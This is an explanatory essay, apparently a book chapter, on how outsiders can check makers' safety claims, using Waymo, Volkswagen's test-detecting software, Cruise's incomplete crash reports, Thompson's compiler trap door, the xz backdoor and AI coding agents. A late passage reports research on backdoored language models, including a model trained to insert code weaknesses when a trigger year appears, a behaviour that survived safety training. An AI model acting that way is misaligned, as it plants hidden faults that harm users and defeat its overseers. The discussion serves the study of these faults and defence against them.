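Millions of human drivers make mistakes around roadworks every year, but nobody responds by banning all human drivers from freeways. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more readily than in a human who makes similar mistakes. Participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some first watched a statistical algorithm make predictions and saw how far off they were. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's next predictions or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

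*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of attitudes to driverless cars, with 4,566 participants. People wanted the cars to be extremely safe, perhaps unrealistically so, before they would use them. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. A car that is safer than the average driver still seems like a step down to people who think they drive more safely than the car. If their demands delay a car that is safer than the average driver, people will die in crashes it would have avoided.

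The participants in the 2015 experiments were making a mistake, since they had seen the scores and still bet on the side that had done worse. But a harsh reaction to a machine's error isn't always a bias. When a man in Phoenix drives into a construction zone, we learn something about him and almost nothing about a woman driving in Austin, whereas when a Waymo does it, we learn something about 4,488 cars. Under Bayes' rule, it makes sense to react more strongly to the Waymo's error.

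How much one error tells us about future errors depends on the kind of error. Nobody can predict a student's career exactly, so when an algorithm's forecast is off by ten places, the student was probably just unpredictable, and the miss is weak evidence about the next forecast. But when a car drives between two cones, any car with the same software may do it again at the next set of cones. The participants in the experiments treated forecasting misses as if they were repeatable faults like this one. A commentator who dismisses the closed-lane incidents because nobody was hurt makes the opposite mistake, treating a fault that may recur as an isolated miss.

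Because every Waymo runs the same software, one car's safe trip is evidence about all of them, just as one car's error is. The fleet could therefore build up in a few years a record that would take one human driver hundreds of lifetimes to match. A critic who generalizes from a crash has to generalize from the uneventful miles as well. Someone who already knows the crash rate should expect some crashes, and should not lower their opinion each time another one makes the news. They should change their mind if a new kind of failure appears, or if an old one recurs after Waymo said it had fixed it.

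Another sensible reason to want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver is that the next update may make the car worse. Waymo's injury crash rate is so far below its human benchmark that it could rise more than fivefold after an update and still be no higher than the benchmark. A car that was only 10% safer than people would lose that advantage if an update made it slightly worse. However, a low crash rate would not have kept San Francisco's streets clear during the power cut, because the cars needed to be able to pull over without human approval.

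## Volkswagen and Cruise: makers who hid what their cars did

Waymo's faulty updates seem to have been honest mistakes. Another part of the verification argument is that some makers deceive, as Volkswagen did for years with the software in its diesel cars.

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The American limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile. Technicians test a model by driving a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a pattern of speeds that the government publishes in advance. Software can easily distinguish rollers from a road because the wheels turn for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's engine software used clues like this to detect official tests, and ran the pollution controls at full strength during them. On the road it turned the controls down, which spared the company the cost and compromises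 of building a car that was always clean.

In 2013, a small team at West Virginia University measured what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. A research group that wanted cleaner diesels in Europe paid for the work, hoping to show that the stricter American rules were achievable. The team connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, on freeways, in city traffic and up a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 2,500 miles between Los Angeles and Seattle.

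A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit except on a rural climb, so it is hard to blame the instruments or the roads for the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory.

When the team published these results in May 2014, they did not know what caused the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it recalled nearly half a million cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without a better explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted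 what the software did. In a notice of violation dated September 18, which covered about 482,000 American cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, the EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

The laboratories measured Volkswagen's cars correctly, and the cars really were clean while they were on the rollers. But a test shows how a system behaves outside the test only if the system cannot detect the test. A clean car and a dirty car that detects the test are equally likely to pass, so under Bayes' rule no number of passes changes the odds between them. The earlier cap on a maker's evidence came from the chance that the maker would lie about a result. Here, even a test run by an honest outsider didn't give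 independent evidence, because the maker's software could alter the result.

Regulators of driverless cars may run into a milder version of this. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned federal rule on assessing the cars' performance, with tests that are to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Repeatable tests are fair to competing companies, but a test that never changes is the easiest to recognize. Even without cheating, engineers who know that the test includes a child running out from behind a parked van can spend months on that case and neglect the others. Regulators can guard against this by varying the details without warning, or by measuring ordinary use, as the West Virginia team did.

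A company would find it hard to fake a crash record from public streets the way Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, since the car has to avoid real collisions on every trip. The company could more easily mislead people by leaving things out of the record.

### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Nissan's driver fled. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together what happened from the work of Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause.

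| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman stepped into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
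| 0 | The Cruise car hit her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moved off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | 0 |

Cruise said in a public statement that the first impact was unavoidable. Exponent had calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Most people take about a second to react, so a driver who waited until then would probably have hit her too. But the Nissan had struck her more than two seconds earlier, in full view of the Cruise car's camera, and an attentive driver might have started braking at that point. The paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the woman even crossed, but its designers hadn't made it consider that other road users might hit each other.

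The car's next actions are harder to excuse. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after side impacts instead of staying put. A map error also kept the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet, although one of its cameras showed her lower legs the whole time. It stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

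Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, meaning that nothing had broken and the program ran as written. The designers hadn't provided for a person under the car. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without looking. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car wait for remote staff to approve any movement. Requests for approval stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, but crashes with pedestrians are rare enough that these requests wouldn't cause a queue. Cruise changed its software and recalled 950 cars that November.

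### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission, which licenses paid taxi rides. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3, and that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, had the information before the briefings.

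| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise never told them about the dragging. |
| San Francisco mayor's office | Cruise tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. |
| NHTSA | Cruise did the same in the meeting, but sent a copy of the full video within hours. Its first written reports left out the dragging, and its 30-day report included it. |
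| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise employees say they played the full video. The DMV says it saw only part. Cruise did not mention the dragging. |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Cruise played the full video and discussed the dragging. |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise employees say the commission declined to watch the video. The commission accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information. |

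According to Fortune (2024), early messages to some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise's press staff also drafted a talking point for reporters saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The staff didn't yet know this was misleading, but the company did not correct the public account once it knew.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video, and had expected officials to ask about anything that concerned them. Its executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. One complained around midnight that the company was afraid to release "an exonerating video". Another asked for a clip that would end as the woman landed in front of the car. Most employees had not yet heard about the dragging, though, and the lawyers found that Cruise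 probably never showed that clip to regulators. Cruise's account of the Nissan's role was true, and that may have made it easier to leave out the dragging.

The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators. They found that the evidence "does not establish" an intention to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that nobody intended to. They interviewed no regulators, some contractors who had been at the scene did not give interviews, and a forensic review couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), a law professor, observed that GM was also the firm's client, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

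In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, which it had sent to NHTSA the day after the crash, omitted the dragging. The commissioned investigation was thorough, and its account of who knew what was damning, but its findings on motive were less serious than what Cruise later admitted.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped running its cars nationwide, its chief executive left, and it cut about a quarter of its workforce. It paid $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. According to Fortune, it had first offered the commission $75,000. The fines were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had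 spent on Cruise. Losing the permits mattered far more, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the driverless taxi business.

The technical fault and the reporting fault need different remedies. The cars would have needed new software even if Cruise had told everyone about the dragging that morning. A company willing to file a false report is also a poor source of evidence about everything else, however its car behaved after the impact. Cruise did report a collision with an injured pedestrian, so anyone counting injury crashes would have counted this one correctly. But it left out the dragging, which pointed to a dangerous fault that a regulator needs to know about to have it fixed.

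### The order to report crashes

Cruise had filed its false report under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order currently applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, which must report certain crashes if the driverless system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers serious crashes with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. The duty to report begins when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the details.

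NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025:

| Driverless crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital, or a car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any less serious crash | Report monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car struck something or was the only vehicle |
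| No crashes that month | File a report saying so | No report |

NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that one-day reports forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency itself often took several days to begin following up. It expects the revised order to take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency's chief counsel said the changes would let companies develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

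The longer deadline seems reasonable. Cruise knew about the dragging within hours, so it had time to file an accurate report within one day, and a five-day deadline would not have prevented a false one. The new damage threshold, though, means that researchers can't directly compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. If another driver lightly bumps a stationary driverless car, the company may no longer have to report it.

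NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows companies to claim that three items are confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. In the description, a company must mark the words it wants withheld. It must also send NHTSA a justification, which the agency can reject. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

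A company that redacts a report still gives NHTSA the full text, which Cruise did not do. But the public sees only the redacted version, so a company can comply fully with the order and still leave outsiders unable to tell what happened. Someone who trusts NHTSA may accept this, but they are then relying on the agency to notice a fault and act on it.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

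Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some crash details private, because they can show competitors how a car's sensors and software work. In a court case over the Washington Post's attempt to obtain redacted crash details, Tesla argued that publishing software versions would help rivals work out how well each version performed. Federal law also protects trade secrets and personal information, and NHTSA can't waive that protection to satisfy public curiosity. A company that expects its early guesses about a crash to be reported in the news may also write as little as it can, which would make its reports less useful to the agency.

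Consumer Reports (2026), an American nonprofit that tests products, accepts that real trade secrets may deserve protection, but argues that companies should hardly ever be allowed to keep details of a crash on a public road secret. It also objects that companies only have to report crashes they have heard about. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time, but had not set them up to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company that has the technology to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes.

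Tesla's filings show how much companies can withhold under the present rules. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. In September 2026, the company began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that it met federal safety standards. NHTSA estimates in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that about 1,000 of the cars exist. The agency sent Tesla 21 questions, and the public version of Tesla's answer contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

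The critics have the better case on crash descriptions. A bystander can watch a car stop in a traffic lane, so the stop can't be much of a secret, even if the code that caused it is. Waymo publishes descriptions of its crashes and remains the leading company in the industry, which suggests that publishing them doesn't ruin a company. The argument about software versions is harder to settle, because passengers would want to know the same things that a rival could learn from them. Assessing an update would also take data on the miles driven with each version, which the order does not require.

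NHTSA had a chance to change this in 2026, when it sought approval to keep the order for another three years. Most of the fourteen comments it received were supportive but asked for changes. NHTSA left the order as it was, and gave its reasons in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It declined to add mileage because it sees the order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which the engineer Steven Shladover had called for in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. Some commenters wanted the reports independently verified, but NHTSA replied that this would delay information it needs quickly. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for changes.

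Congress has considered replacing the order. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would create a national crash repository open to state and local transport agencies, but bar them from requiring reports it already covers, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), an advocacy group, told a House subcommittee that the draft would require less crash reporting than the existing order. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A single federal system risks removing a source of duplicate reports like those that helped to expose Cruise.

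### How outsiders found out

Volkswagen strongly supports the verification argument, because people who distrusted the company would have been right, but it is also a counterexample to the argument's conclusion. The West Virginia team measured what the cars emitted without relying on Volkswagen's honesty, and the company's false explanations could not change the readings. The same measurements also gave people a reason to rely on the BMW's pollution controls on most of those routes, whatever they thought of BMW. Volkswagen's confession was needed only to explain why its cars' readings were so high.

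Cruise is a less clear-cut example because the best evidence was video from its own car. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency. By then Cruise had given the full video to NHTSA and discussed the dragging with three city agencies, so it could not keep officials from comparing what they knew. Some evidence at the scene was also outside Cruise's control. Firefighters found the woman pinned under the car, and one of Cruise's contractors photographed a trail of blood on the street. Without the video, investigators might have worked out that the car had moved, but they could hardly have learned why.

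These exposures do not prove that deception usually fails, because nobody can cite the deceptions that are still secret. Volkswagen sold cars with the software for about six years before anyone caught it, and the deception might have continued longer if a research group had not paid for road tests for an unrelated reason. Collecting independent evidence requires money, equipment and access.

News coverage alone includes too few incidents for this purpose. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found only 75 driverless car incidents in a database of media reports covering more than ten years, and none in 57% of the months. They compare the database with the collision reports that California requires, which they treat as the true record. Those reports are certainly more complete, but companies write them, as they do the federal reports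 that the insurance institute used to study Waymo.

One way to check a company's crash reports is to compare them with a list it doesn't control. Suppose a company reports 1,000 crashes, police files contain 200 crashes involving its cars, and the company reported 190 of those. The company has reported 95% of the crashes the police know about. If it is just as likely to miss a crash the police don't know about, the true total is about 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or 1,053. But a dishonest company would leave out the crashes it thinks nobody else recorded, so it could hide many more than 53 and still appear to have reported 95%.

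Comparing the lists therefore works better for serious crashes, which are hard to keep out of other people's records, than for scraped bumpers. NHTSA already compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. If it published the number of crashes it found that way and the share of them each company had reported, people who distrust the companies could judge how much of the record was missing.

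## Thompson's compiler: what reading the code cannot show

Volkswagen got away with cheating for years partly because hardly anyone outside the company could read its engine software. An obvious remedy is to publish the code, and the 2018 essay on self-driving cars argued that the law should require this. The reasoning is that if anyone can read a program, nobody has to trust the people who wrote it, because any dishonest instruction would be visible.

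However, people inspect a program in one form and the car runs it in another. Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that a trained person can follow. Before a processor can run the program, another program called a *compiler* must translate the source into a *binary*, a long string of ones and zeros that encodes very small steps, such as copying a number from one place to another. Inspecting the source therefore tells people about the car only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

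A suspicious reader could then inspect the compiler's source, but an earlier compiler translated that source too. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next.

### How an alteration can outlive its source

Ken Thompson exploited this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He began with a harmless example. C programmers type a backslash and a letter to represent characters that don't show on the page, such as a vertical tab. To add the symbol for a vertical tab to a compiler, someone first has to state in the source that it means character number 11. After compiling that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the new compiler already translates it to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

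Thompson then did the same with something hostile:

1. He altered the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix program that checks passwords, it added instructions to accept a password of his own as well as the real one. The source of the password program looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have become suspicious.
2. He added a second alteration. When the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both alterations into the copy.
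3. He compiled this source once, installed the resulting binary, and deleted both alterations from the source.

After that, the source of both programs was clean, but anyone who recompiled the compiler with the installed binary put both alterations back. A customer who refused ready-made binaries and compiled everything from source would have been no safer.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," especially code from companies that employ people like him. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. He had also altered the tool that programmers would have used to examine the binary. Thompson said the compiler never left Bell Labs, but in 2009 a virus called Induc spread by infecting Delphi compilers,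 which then infected the programs they compiled.

Thompson said he got the idea from an Air Force document he could no longer identify. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) confirmed that it was their 1974 security study of Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. To show how easily software could carry a *trap door*, a hidden way in, they had planted a disabled one in the Multics development system at MIT. The manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. Their published report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

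### From clean source to honest people

An honest programmer who writes clean source for the password program will still ship a trap door she has never heard of if she compiles it with the altered compiler. Thompson's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, but a customer who rightly trusted this programmer would still get the trap door. To be safe by trusting people alone, the customer would have to trust everyone who ever worked on an ancestor of that compiler, and nobody could list them all.

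The attack makes trusting the author as unreliable as reading the source. Thompson showed that reading a program's source code can't prove that the program is free of malicious code. People would have to rely on the makers' honesty only if there were no other way to check. Reading the binary is possible in principle, but Wheeler considers it impractical for a large compiler that changes often. He proposed comparing binaries instead.

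### Wheeler's second compiler

David Wheeler calls his method *diverse double-compiling*. Henry Spencer had posted the idea online in 1998, in a few sentences. It relies on the fact that different binaries can behave the same way. Given a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, two sound compilers will almost certainly produce different binaries, because they choose different machine instructions, but both binaries will print 4.

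The same is true when the program is a compiler, except that its output is a binary instead of a 4. Suppose that a customer has a compiler from a supplier, along with its source, and suspects that the two don't correspond. In the simplest case, where the supplier used the compiler to compile itself, the customer proceeds as follows:

1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler, which should reproduce itself exactly. An altered compiler can pass this step too, but a failure shows that the customer is missing some detail of how the supplier built it.
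2. Compile the same source with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that looks different from the suspect one but should behave as the source says.
3. Use the new compiler to compile the source again.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source, then it and the new compiler are two translations of one program. They must produce the same output from the same input, so the binary from step 3 will be an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the binary from step 3 will lack them, because steps 2 and 3 did not use the suspect compiler.

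Wheeler tried double-compiling on four compilers. Another researcher had deliberately corrupted one of them, a small Lisp compiler. It translated an ordinary arithmetic program correctly and could reproduce itself from clean source, so it would have passed the usual tests. Double-compiling exposed the corruption, and the differences it found included instructions for recognising a login program.

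The largest compiler Wheeler tested was GCC, the standard compiler on Linux systems, which he checked with a commercial compiler from Intel. The two binaries matched only after he had tracked down several innocent differences. For example, GCC's binary contained the name of the folder in which he had built it, and its build process failed to rebuild one library that its documentation said it would. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may have nothing to do with sabotage. The match also did not show that other people's copies of GCC were free of sabotage. Wheeler had to build a copy specially for the test because the suppliers of his Linux system had not recorded enough about how they built theirs.

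### What a match shows

Wheeler proved mathematically that a match means the binary corresponds to the source, if certain assumptions hold. The second compiler must interpret the language as the source requires. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The customer needs genuine copies of the source and binary, and a comparison tool that nobody has rigged. The second compiler and the computer it runs on must not contain a trap that would affect the result in the same way as one in the suspect compiler.

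This last assumption is much weaker than assuming that a maker is honest. The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as its tampering doesn't produce the same bits as the first compiler's. If the makers of GCC and the makers of Intel's compiler had each planted a trap door without knowing of the other's, the binaries would almost certainly differ. To pass the test, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers to identical effect, usually without knowing which second compiler the customer will choose. In an earlier paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a compiler much older than the suspect one or running the test on a different kind of processor.

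In the 27-program experiment, programs by people who had never met failed on the same inputs, which might seem to undermine this. Wheeler replies that those failures were accidents, and that nobody writes a self-copying trap door by accident. His reply is convincing about mistakes, but one well-funded attacker may have deliberately corrupted both compilers.

Suppose that the customer sees a 10% chance that the suspect compiler is corrupt and, if it is, a 5% chance that the same attacker has corrupted the second compiler to match. If a clean compiler always passes, the chance of corruption after a match is:

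0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = about 0.55%

That is 18 times lower than before. Repeating the test with a third compiler would help less, because an attacker who could corrupt two compilers may well have corrupted others. If the chance of that is 20%, a second match cuts the figure only to a fifth, about 0.11%. Wheeler accepts that unless somebody has proved the second compiler and its environment correct, a match is not a mathematical proof but "more like a legal one".

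A match shows only that the binary contains nothing that is missing from the source. Somebody still has to read the source, though the public doesn't have to. Wheeler points out that a company could show its source to an organisation customers trust, which would run the test and publish a digital fingerprint of the binary. Car owners could then check that their cars run that binary without seeing the company's code.

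### Building the same program twice

Attackers can also break into the computer that builds a program for release, without changing the compiler. This happened to SolarWinds, an American software company, in an attack discovered in 2020. The intruders added their code during the build, so the company's own source code looked clean while thousands of customers installed the altered program.

The 2018 essay called for reproducible builds in cars, and Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites SolarWinds as a reason to want them. If an outsider rebuilds a program from the same source, using the same instructions and build environment, any tampering on the official machine will show up as a difference between the two binaries.

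A digital signature is weaker evidence. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that an online code library's signature on a file shows that the file is the one somebody uploaded. A release that a thief uploads with stolen credentials gets the same signature as a genuine one.

Most builds that fail to reproduce do so for mundane reasons, such as recording the time they ran. Debian, a Linux system maintained by volunteers, has spent more than a decade removing these causes. Levsen (2026) reports in *reproduce.debian.net* that by May 2026 independent rebuilding had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next version. That month, Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now holds back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop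 being reproducible, although Gevers (2026), of the release team, added that there would be exceptions. Levsen, who presents the rebuilding service, asks "do you really want to put all your trust in me?" and urges other people to run their own.

Software that can be checked now may become impossible to check later. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and most of the rest failed because components they needed had disappeared. Of those that built, 94% matched the original, so about 22% of all the versions could no longer be confirmed. Someone investigating an old car crash could have the same problem unless the manufacturer had kept the tools it used to build the car's software.

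Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack, because people who all rebuild with the same altered compiler will get the same altered binary. Some developers therefore try to do without an inherited compiler. They start with a program so small that a person can check its binary by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they can build a modern compiler. Programmers call this *bootstrapping*. In the podcast episode *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, Bressers (2026) describes its difficulties as something almost nobody thinks about anymore. In 2023, the developers of Guix, another Linux system, built it from a starting program of 357 bytes. That program still needed an existing operating system and a processor, and Thompson had warned that a bug planted in the processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

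### The helpful stranger

All of these methods compare a binary with its source. None would have caught the trap door that appeared in 2024 in xz, a free data-compression library used on most Linux systems.

Lasse Collin, an unpaid programmer, had maintained xz largely alone for years. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that Collin worked too slowly and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing new versions. The version released in February 2024 contained a trap door. It would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on the Linux systems where the remote login program also loads xz.

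Jia Tan had hidden most of the hostile code in the project's public files, disguised as damaged test data. The script that extracted it was only in the package that Linux distributors downloaded. Comparing that package with the public files would have revealed the script, but such packages normally contain extra files, so the script didn't stand out. As Levsen says, reproducible builds don't make insecure software secure. Rebuilding xz from the package would have reproduced the trap door, and Wheeler's test would have confirmed only that the compiler had worked correctly.

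Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the trap door while measuring the database's performance. Remote logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the first affected release. By then the trap door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

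This case supports the verification argument's claim that some makers deceive, but trying to trust only the right people would not have helped much. Collin and the distributors had good reasons to trust Jia Tan, who had been helpful for more than two years. But a patient attacker would have been just as helpful, so good conduct was as weak a guide to Jia Tan's intentions as a clean test on rollers was to a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Freund's timings, like the odd error at General Motors, came from the running program and did not depend on anybody's character. He was also lucky, since he might not have noticed a trap door that ran half a second faster.

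### When the programmer is an AI agent

In October 2024, Google's chief executive told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. AI agents can now review the code too. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* that this brings back Thompson's problem, because one agent's output becomes the next one's starting point.

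They imagine a developer who uses six AI tools. ChatGPT plans a product, Claude works out the requirements, Claude Code designs the software, GitHub Copilot writes it, and two others review and test it. The developer approves the design once and never looks at it again. If the design contains a false assumption, Copilot builds on it, and the developer is relying on Claude Code without thinking about it. V and colleagues call this *propagated trust*, although it is mostly reliance in the sense used here. Their framework first asks whether a developer, another agent or an organisation is doing the relying. It then distinguishes four arrangements, which call for different evidence:

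| Arrangement | How people or agents use the output | What most needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | A person checks it before it takes effect | That it does the task and suits the project |
| Delegated | It takes effect without review | That the agent is consistent and its failures are recoverable |
| Process | Agents revise it repeatedly | That it does the task and the revisions are consistent |
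| Propagated | Other people or agents build on it | That it suits the project, others can check it and its failures are recoverable |

The same correction to a program can therefore need different evidence in different settings. A developer who reads it first may notice that it doesn't fit the surrounding code, but if an agent installs it unread, any fault may stay hidden until the program fails in use.

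V and colleagues propose that agents attach a record to whatever they pass on, listing what they checked and what they could not. This should help with honest errors, since the record would show the next agent which assumptions to examine. But an agent that misunderstood the task may also be wrong about what it checked, so the record has the same weakness as a car company's report on its own trials. V and colleagues have not tested whether such records prevent mistakes.

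Thompson's attack had a hidden trigger and a way of copying itself, and experiments have produced rough equivalents of both in language models. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The preference did not carry over when the two models were built on different base models. That is a reason to have an unrelated model check an agent's work, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler.

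Wheeler's test doesn't carry over to agents that write programs, though. It works because a faithful compiler has only one correct output for the customer to compare. Two agents asked for the same program will usually write different ones, and even one agent may write different programs on two attempts. The customer would then have to show that the two programs always behave alike, and no mechanical procedure can do that for every pair of programs.

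A premise of the verification argument is that people carry out every check on software, which is no longer true when agents review code. Defenders of the argument can reply that people made the agents, but engineers train agents on examples, so even an honest company can release one with faults that nobody there knows about. Trusting the company is therefore a weaker reason to trust its agent's code than trusting a programmer is to trust code the programmer wrote.

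The argument's doubts about error apply to the agents, and people can address them by measuring how often an agent's code fails tests the agent did not write. Its doubts about honesty apply mainly to the makers, who may know of a fault and keep quiet. Only the makers and the companies that sell the finished software can answer for the harm it does. Someone who distrusts a carmaker and its coding agents equally can still test the braking software in the finished car without relying on either one's reports.

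## The seL4 kernel and machine-checked proofs

Testing a car's braking software covers only the situations somebody thinks to try, and even a tiny program can have too many inputs to test. A program that returns the larger of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, which would take a computer 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. A proof covers them all in two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, which is correct. Otherwise it returns the second, which is also correct.

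*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the aim as M ⊨ P, meaning that the program M satisfies the property P. The proof for a real program can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for people to check reliably, so engineers write it in a language that a *proof assistant* can process. The assistant's core is a small checking program with a fixed list of logical rules. One rule might be that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". The checker goes through the proof line by line and rejects the whole proof if any line doesn't follow from earlier ones by one of the rules.

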